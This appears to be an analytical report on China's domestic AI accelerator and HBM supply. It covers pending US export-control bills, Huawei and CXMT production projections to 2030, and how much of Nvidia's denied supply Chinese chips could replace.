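Foreign toolmakers still sell a lot of chipmaking equipment to China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American toolmakers, together sold $19 billion there in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, although direct shipments from the US to China fell by 34%. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from around 30% in 2025. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects Chinese factory construction to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

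### The bills before Congress

The HBM ban of December 2024 was still the main control on memory in December 2026. Three bills in Congress would tighten the controls on chips and machines.

| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | More demand for Chinese accelerators |
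| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sold abroad | Less smuggling of accelerators, so more demand for Chinese ones |
| MATCH Act | Ban sales of immersion DUV machines to China and restrict equipment and servicing for five Chinese chipmakers | Slower growth in dies and memory |

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would affect domestic supply most. Its restrictions would cover all factories, subsidiaries and affiliates of SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the flash-memory maker YMTC, so these companies could no longer get machines by setting up a new subsidiary. Its ban on immersion machines would cover all of China except factories that American or allied companies control, according to Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors.

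The bill gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Senator Andy Kim explains that if they don't make progress, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to foreign machines that use American software, technology or components. Nearly all advanced chipmaking tools use at least one of these.

Its sponsors have already weakened it. In April they dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, and softened the limits on servicing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, ASML would have needed American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban. The effect on SMIC's existing output would depend on how many licences Washington granted.

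All three bills entered a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them. Support in Congress grew in November after a spy scandal involving Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of working for China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the final defence package.

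Huang's position may have shifted. At a Senate hearing that day, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier chip bill, "and now you're saying you're for it". Huang said he did not recall a comment Banks attributed to him, Faisal writes.

None of the three bills had become law by 8 December, and the MATCH Act could still be left out of the defence package. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister planned to visit Washington that week to argue against it. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, had called the act "extremely unwise".

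### How the bills would affect output

Even if the MATCH Act passes in December, Chinese companies will have had a long warning. Officials would have 60 days to list the restricted machines and factories, and allies would have 150 days to respond. If the president signed the bill on 31 December, unilateral American controls could begin between late May and late July 2027, depending on whether those periods overlap, or 14 to 16 months after the bill's introduction. Machines that arrive before then could still add to wafer output in 2028.

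The restrictions on CXMT may matter more to accelerator output than the ban on DUV machines. Huawei is shorter of memory than of dies, and CXMT still relies on Tokyo Electron for machines that drill the vertical connections in HBM. If Japan or the US blocked those sales, CXMT would have to expand with Chinese machines or those it already had in storage. JCET and Tongfu, the assembly firms preparing to stack CXMT's memory, are not among the five named companies. Without a countrywide rule, they could import tools for that work, which is why Patel and colleagues argue for one.

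The AI Overwatch Act would probably do less to increase Chinese supply than Huang's argument implies. US rules already bar Blackwell sales, so the bill would mainly make the ban harder to reverse. An 18-month ban that began at the end of 2026 would also expire in mid-2028, about when Chinese factories approved today might start production. Their owners would still have to guess whether Washington would extend the ban, and whether Beijing would keep Nvidia out if Washington let the ban expire.

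## How much of the denied supply could be replaced by 2030?

Chinese companies already make more AI computing power each year than Nvidia's H20 sales supplied to China in 2024, but much less than Chinese customers would probably buy from Nvidia without restrictions. Huawei might produce 3 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would probably replace less than half of what those customers would buy.

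### Replace what?

Nvidia sold about one million H20s in China in 2024, by outside estimates. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak computing speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second. A million H20s therefore equal about 150,000 H100s in peak computing power and have a total memory bandwidth of 4 million terabytes per second.

Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is nearly six times that in computing power but about the same in memory bandwidth, at 3.9 million terabytes per second. Units with Chinese HBM provide only about 1 million terabytes per second of this bandwidth. A company that used H20s mainly to generate answers could still be worse off without them.

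It is harder to estimate what Chinese companies would buy with no controls. One way is to assume they would take a share of Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI puts at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, in 2026. The 10% and 25% shares in the table are assumptions.

| Supply to be replaced | H100-equivalents | Huawei's 880,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One million H20s | 150,000 | 590% |
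| 10% of Nvidia's 2026 output | 2.3 million | 38% |
| 25% of Nvidia's 2026 output | 5.75 million | 15% |

At $40,000 a chip, the two shares would cost $24 billion and $59 billion. Both are plausible, since the research firm Bernstein forecasts a Chinese accelerator market of $37 billion in 2025 and $69 billion in 2027, according to Aigazine. Including the other Chinese designers raises domestic output to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 48% of the first share and 19% of the second.

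The shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest because China still imports some chips, including the 678,000 accelerators Nvidia shipped there in the first half of 2026.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to whether a customer can switch. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Ascends, but Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, says it developed its Kimi K3 model entirely on Chinese chips, Zafar reports.

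### One per cent of Nvidia in 2028

Epoch AI projects the AI chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out stockpiles, smuggling and chips with slower memory. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers, adds a small amount of HBM from XMC, and lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's output to 65% by 2028. In the projection, Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in both 2027 and 2028.

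On these assumptions, Huawei makes just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia makes more than 20 times as many as Huawei.

Huawei's total corresponds to about 980,000 Ascend 960s with 288 gigabytes of memory each. With 500 memory dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, CXMT would need an overall HBM yield of about 43%. Morgan Stanley's figure for November 2026 was 40%, so the projection doesn't depend on a large improvement. It could be too low if CXMT learns quickly.

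Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead into two ratios, one comparing how much usable HBM each company has and the other comparing how much performance each gets per gigabyte. Multiplying the ratios gives Nvidia's total lead.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
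| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The 200-fold lead in 2026 is larger than the 26-fold lead implied by Huawei's full output, because most of that output uses foreign HBM or slower memory.

Huawei gains ground on memory as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips also get faster, which offsets much of that gain. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's to only 3.2%. Bandwidth is the more useful comparison for a company that mostly runs trained models.

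Part of the growing gap in computing power per gigabyte comes from Huawei's own designs. The 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DT has about 190 gigabytes of HBM for each H100-equivalent of computing power, and the 960DT has about 285. If Huawei kept the 950DT's ratio, Nvidia's chips would have about six times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's in 2028, instead of nine times, and Huawei could make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents from the same memory.

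Nvidia's plans are uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, although early reports put it at a terabyte. If each chip had a terabyte and were twice as fast as the current Rubin chip, Nvidia would get less than half as much computing power from its HBM. Huawei's share would then be about 2%, even if it made no more chips.

### Changing the assumptions

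The next table starts from the reconstruction above and changes one assumption at a time. The last column is the number of SMIC wafers Huawei would need each month. This number assumes that an Ascend 960 has four dies the size of the 950's and that SMIC gets 50 good dies from each wafer, so a wafer provides about ten H100-equivalents after packaging.

| Change | Huawei's 2028 output, in millions of H100-equivalents | SMIC wafers per month |
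|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 8,000 |
| HBM yield of 25% instead of 43% | 0.57 | 5,000 |
| HBM yield of 70% | 1.6 | 13,000 |
| Huawei gets 50% of CXMT's HBM instead of 65% | 0.79 | 7,000 |
| Huawei gets 80% | 1.2 | 10,000 |
| CXMT's expansion runs a year late | 0.52 | 4,000 |
| Huawei smuggles as much HBM as its share of the old stockpile | 1.4 | 12,000 |
| Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply | 11 | 91,000 |
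| Huawei adds a million 960PRs with slower memory | 2.0 | 16,000 |

China's total supply of AI chips depends more on CXMT's yield and timing than on Huawei's share of the HBM, which mostly affects how the chips are split among Chinese companies. If the other designers get as much computing power per unit of HBM as Huawei does, China's total from domestic HBM in 2028 is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, however the companies divide the memory.

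CXMT may also get more memory from each wafer. Ma reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM process in September 2026. Wang and colleagues expect that process to be harder to use for HBM, so yields could fall at first.

Smuggling memory on the largest scale in the table is implausible. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost more than $40 billion, assuming $15 a gigabyte, but at the Shenzhen broker's prices it would cost at least $300 billion. Huawei also couldn't use all that memory unless SMIC hugely increased its chip output.

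Slower memory looks more promising. A million 960PRs would double Huawei's computing output. Huawei hasn't said what memory the 960PR will have, but if each had 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a million of them would use only about 5% of the capacity CXMT expects to have in 2028. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, says Chinese memory makers are also looking at replacing HBM with large quantities of DDR5. Chips with slower memory would suit prompt processing much better than writing answers, which would limit demand for them.

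### When would dies run short?

China reportedly produces fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month. With half going to phones, Huawei would have at most 10,000 a month for accelerators, enough for about 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year. The basic projection for 2028 fits within this limit, but with a 70% HBM yield or a million 960PRs it would exceed the limit, and the supply of dies would then constrain production.

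SMIC will probably have more capacity by 2030. If China produced 60,000 advanced wafers a month and Huawei got 30,000 of them for accelerators, Huawei could make 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Cutting SMIC's defect density from 0.26 to 0.14 per square centimetre would raise yields and reduce the wafers needed in every row by about 40%.

Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, as Nvidia may do with Rubin Ultra. Halving the 960DT's memory would let Huawei make twice as many chips from the same amount of HBM, but Huawei would then need 16,000 SMIC wafers a month. Epoch AI also says that designs that save memory shift the shortage towards SMIC, and it describes its projections as upper limits if dies or packaging run short first.

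### Huawei's faster schedule

Huawei announced new launch dates at its annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. The table compares them with its plan from a year earlier, using 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* and Epoch AI's date for the 970.

| Chip | Plan in September 2025 | Plan in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | fourth quarter of 2027 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | fourth quarter of 2027, as part of the 960 series | third quarter of 2027 |
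| Ascend 970 | fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 |

The change narrows the gap between individual chips. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, which is the ratio between Rubin and the Ascend 950. Rubin would be about 8.8 times as fast as a 960DT with twice the speed of the 950.

Replacing the 950DT with the 960DT early could reduce Huawei's output, though, because the 960DT uses three times as much memory and an earlier launch doesn't give Huawei any more of it. At a 25% HBM yield, Huawei's share of CXMT's memory for 2027 would be enough for 840,000 chips if they were all 950DTs, or about 424,000 H100-equivalents. It would be enough for only 280,000 if they were all 960DTs, or about 283,000 H100-equivalents, and total bandwidth would be a fifth lower.

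The 960DT also needs faster HBM than CXMT has made so far, which is presumably why Huawei has told some customers to expect Korean memory in it. Huawei may still want to launch early, because a stronger chip needs fewer network links and an early launch lets customers start adapting their software.

Huawei doesn't claim that the new dates solve its supply problem. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". Liu Gang, the Chinese economist quoted by Ma, also warned that an innovative design isn't enough without the factories to make it.

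### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI's rough estimate for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that Chinese factories will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, up from about 350,000 at CXMT at the end of 2026, and use 30% of them for HBM. China's HBM capacity would then be 18 times its level at the end of 2026.

This is well above the 1.4 million wafers a month in some other estimates, and Epoch AI itself considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM capacity reasonable. But forecasts of CXMT's growth have been too low before. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028.

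The chip design matters nearly as much as the number of wafers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030. Huawei has published no specifications for this chip, but Epoch AI assumes it has 384 gigabytes of memory and is about as fast as four H100s. Huawei would then make 3 to 4.5 million chips, with four to six times as much HBM as its 2028 output and three times as much computing power per gigabyte. If the 980 had the same ratio of memory to computing power as the 960, Huawei would make only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

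Saving memory this way takes a lot of processor silicon. The 980 would be eight times as fast as the 950, so it would need about 5,300 square millimetres of processor dies on SMIC's N+4 process, unless Huawei found a more efficient design. To make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, Huawei would need roughly 83,000 to 124,000 SMIC wafers a month at today's estimated defect density. If that fell to 0.14 defects per square centimetre, it would need about 50,000 to 75,000. Both ranges are several times China's current advanced output. Beijing's reported targets would cover them, but only if SMIC can get the machines it needs or find substitutes.

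Packaging could also become the limit. A 980's processor dies alone would cover more than six times the area of the largest die a lithography machine can print. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 have room for 5.5 times that area, including the memory. If a 980 had 13 processor dies and 12 memory stacks, and each part were attached as reliably as in the 910C, only 57% of packages would work. Huawei would then get more than a quarter fewer working packages than it would at an 80% yield.

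A more cautious estimate assumes HBM capacity grows tenfold instead of 18-fold. Huawei would then make 7 to 10 million H100-equivalents with the assumed Ascend 980, or 2 to 3 million if its chips keep the 960's ratio of memory to computing power. Chips with slower memory might add another million at the low end, which gives the range of 3 to 10 million. LogicFolding won't help much, because the first Ascend chip to use it isn't due until 2030.

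### Why do the banks expect more?

Banks and brokers are much more optimistic than Epoch AI about Chinese chips.

- J.P. Morgan expects shipments of domestic AI chips to grow from 1 million in 2025 to 5 million in 2028, with Huawei and Cambricon making most of them, according to Zafar. Goldman Sachs has forecast 2.3 million chips from Cambricon alone in 2030.
- UBS expects 10.4 million domestic accelerators in 2030, up from 1.7 million in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银证券：2030年国产AI加速卡市场规模或接近2万亿元* (2026).
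- Bernstein expects Chinese supply to be worth $91 billion in 2028, slightly more than domestic demand of $88 billion, Aigazine reports.

J.P. Morgan's forecast could fit Epoch AI's memory figures if most of the chips are small. Five million accelerators with 96 gigabytes of Chinese HBM each would take about 930,000 HBM wafers at a 43% yield. CXMT and XMC should start processing about 800,000 wafers in time for 2028, and chips with slower memory could easily cover the difference. But at half the computing power of an H100 each, the five million accelerators would provide only 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Five million is also about a tenth of the 52.3 million accelerators that BOCOM International, a Chinese broker, expects the world to ship in 2028, according to 中金在线's *交银国际：上调2027-2028年全球AI加速器出货量预测* (2026).

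UBS's forecast is also consistent with very different amounts of computing power. It assumes an average price of 191,000 yuan in 2030 and revenue growth of about 72% a year, which implies that the average card cost about 78,000 yuan in 2025. Customers might pay the higher price because the cards are better or because they are scarce. UBS expects secure supplies to matter most to competition over the next one to two years. If the average card matched one H100, China would make about 10 million H100-equivalents, and if it matched two, about 21 million.

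Unlike Epoch AI, Bernstein thought chip factories and advanced packaging were probably the main limits in 2025, and it based its forecast on rapid growth in 7-nanometre capacity. It also thought demand might become the limit by 2027, which would push prices down. More 7-nanometre wafers raise output if Huawei can sell chips without HBM, as it did in 2026, but they don't help much with the 950DT and 960DT.

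The forum post *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, by gotodistance, attributes to Bernstein a forecast that Chinese supply will grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, with shortages until 2028. CXMT's output of HBM wafers should grow even faster between 2026 and 2028, but it has to replace the foreign memory that Huawei used in 2026. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* is more pessimistic, finding that advanced processors, HBM and packaging are all severely constrained and that the gap between demand and supply is widening.

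A bigger difference is that Bernstein compares Chinese supply with Chinese spending, while Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia's output. Bernstein expects domestic capacity to exceed total demand by 2028, according to Forkast. This could be true in dollars even if Chinese companies remain far short of computing power. Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, even if a 950DT costs the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, which is well below Huawei's later quotes. A company that spent its whole budget on 950DTs would count as having its demand met, but it would get less than a third of the computing power it could have bought from Nvidia.

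Chinese companies can gain market share without making more chips. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce expects Chinese accelerators to take 90% of the domestic market. If China makes 2 million units and imports another 2 million, its own companies have half the market. Cutting imports to 220,000 would raise their share to 90% with no change in production.

### Beijing's own target

China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of national AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The target equals the capacity of about 10 million H100s if the ministry measures speed at 16-bit precision, or about 5 million at 8-bit.

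This target covers all the machines installed in China, including Nvidia's, yet it is less than Huawei alone would make in one year in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Either the ministry has set an easy target or it doesn't expect Huawei to make anything close to 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Individual projects are already large compared with supply. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

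### How much would that replace?

The share replaced in 2030 depends on Nvidia's output as well as Huawei's. The table uses the same assumed shares of Nvidia's output as before, in two cases. In the first, Nvidia's output stays at its projected 2028 level of about 100 million H100-equivalents. In the second, it doubles from that level by 2030.

| What Chinese companies would buy | H100-equivalents | Replaced by 3–10 million | Replaced by 12–18 million |
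|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of Nvidia's output, no growth after 2028 | 10 million | 30–100% | 120–180% |
| 25%, no growth | 25 million | 12–40% | 48–72% |
| 10%, output doubles | 20 million | 15–50% | 60–90% |
| 25%, output doubles | 50 million | 6–20% | 24–36% |

Nvidia is unlikely to stop growing, since Epoch AI expects its output to more than quadruple between 2026 and 2028. The lower two rows are therefore more realistic. Other Chinese designers would add to Huawei's total, perhaps by half if they get about a third of the country's HBM and use it as well as Huawei does. New US restrictions on chipmaking machines would push the total towards the low end.

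China will probably replace the H20s much sooner. If Huawei puts its 2027 share of CXMT's memory into 950DTs, those chips will have a total memory bandwidth of about 3.4 million terabytes per second, close to that of the million H20s. Under Epoch AI's projection for 2028, chips with Chinese HBM alone will have more than twice the H20s' bandwidth and over six times their computing power.
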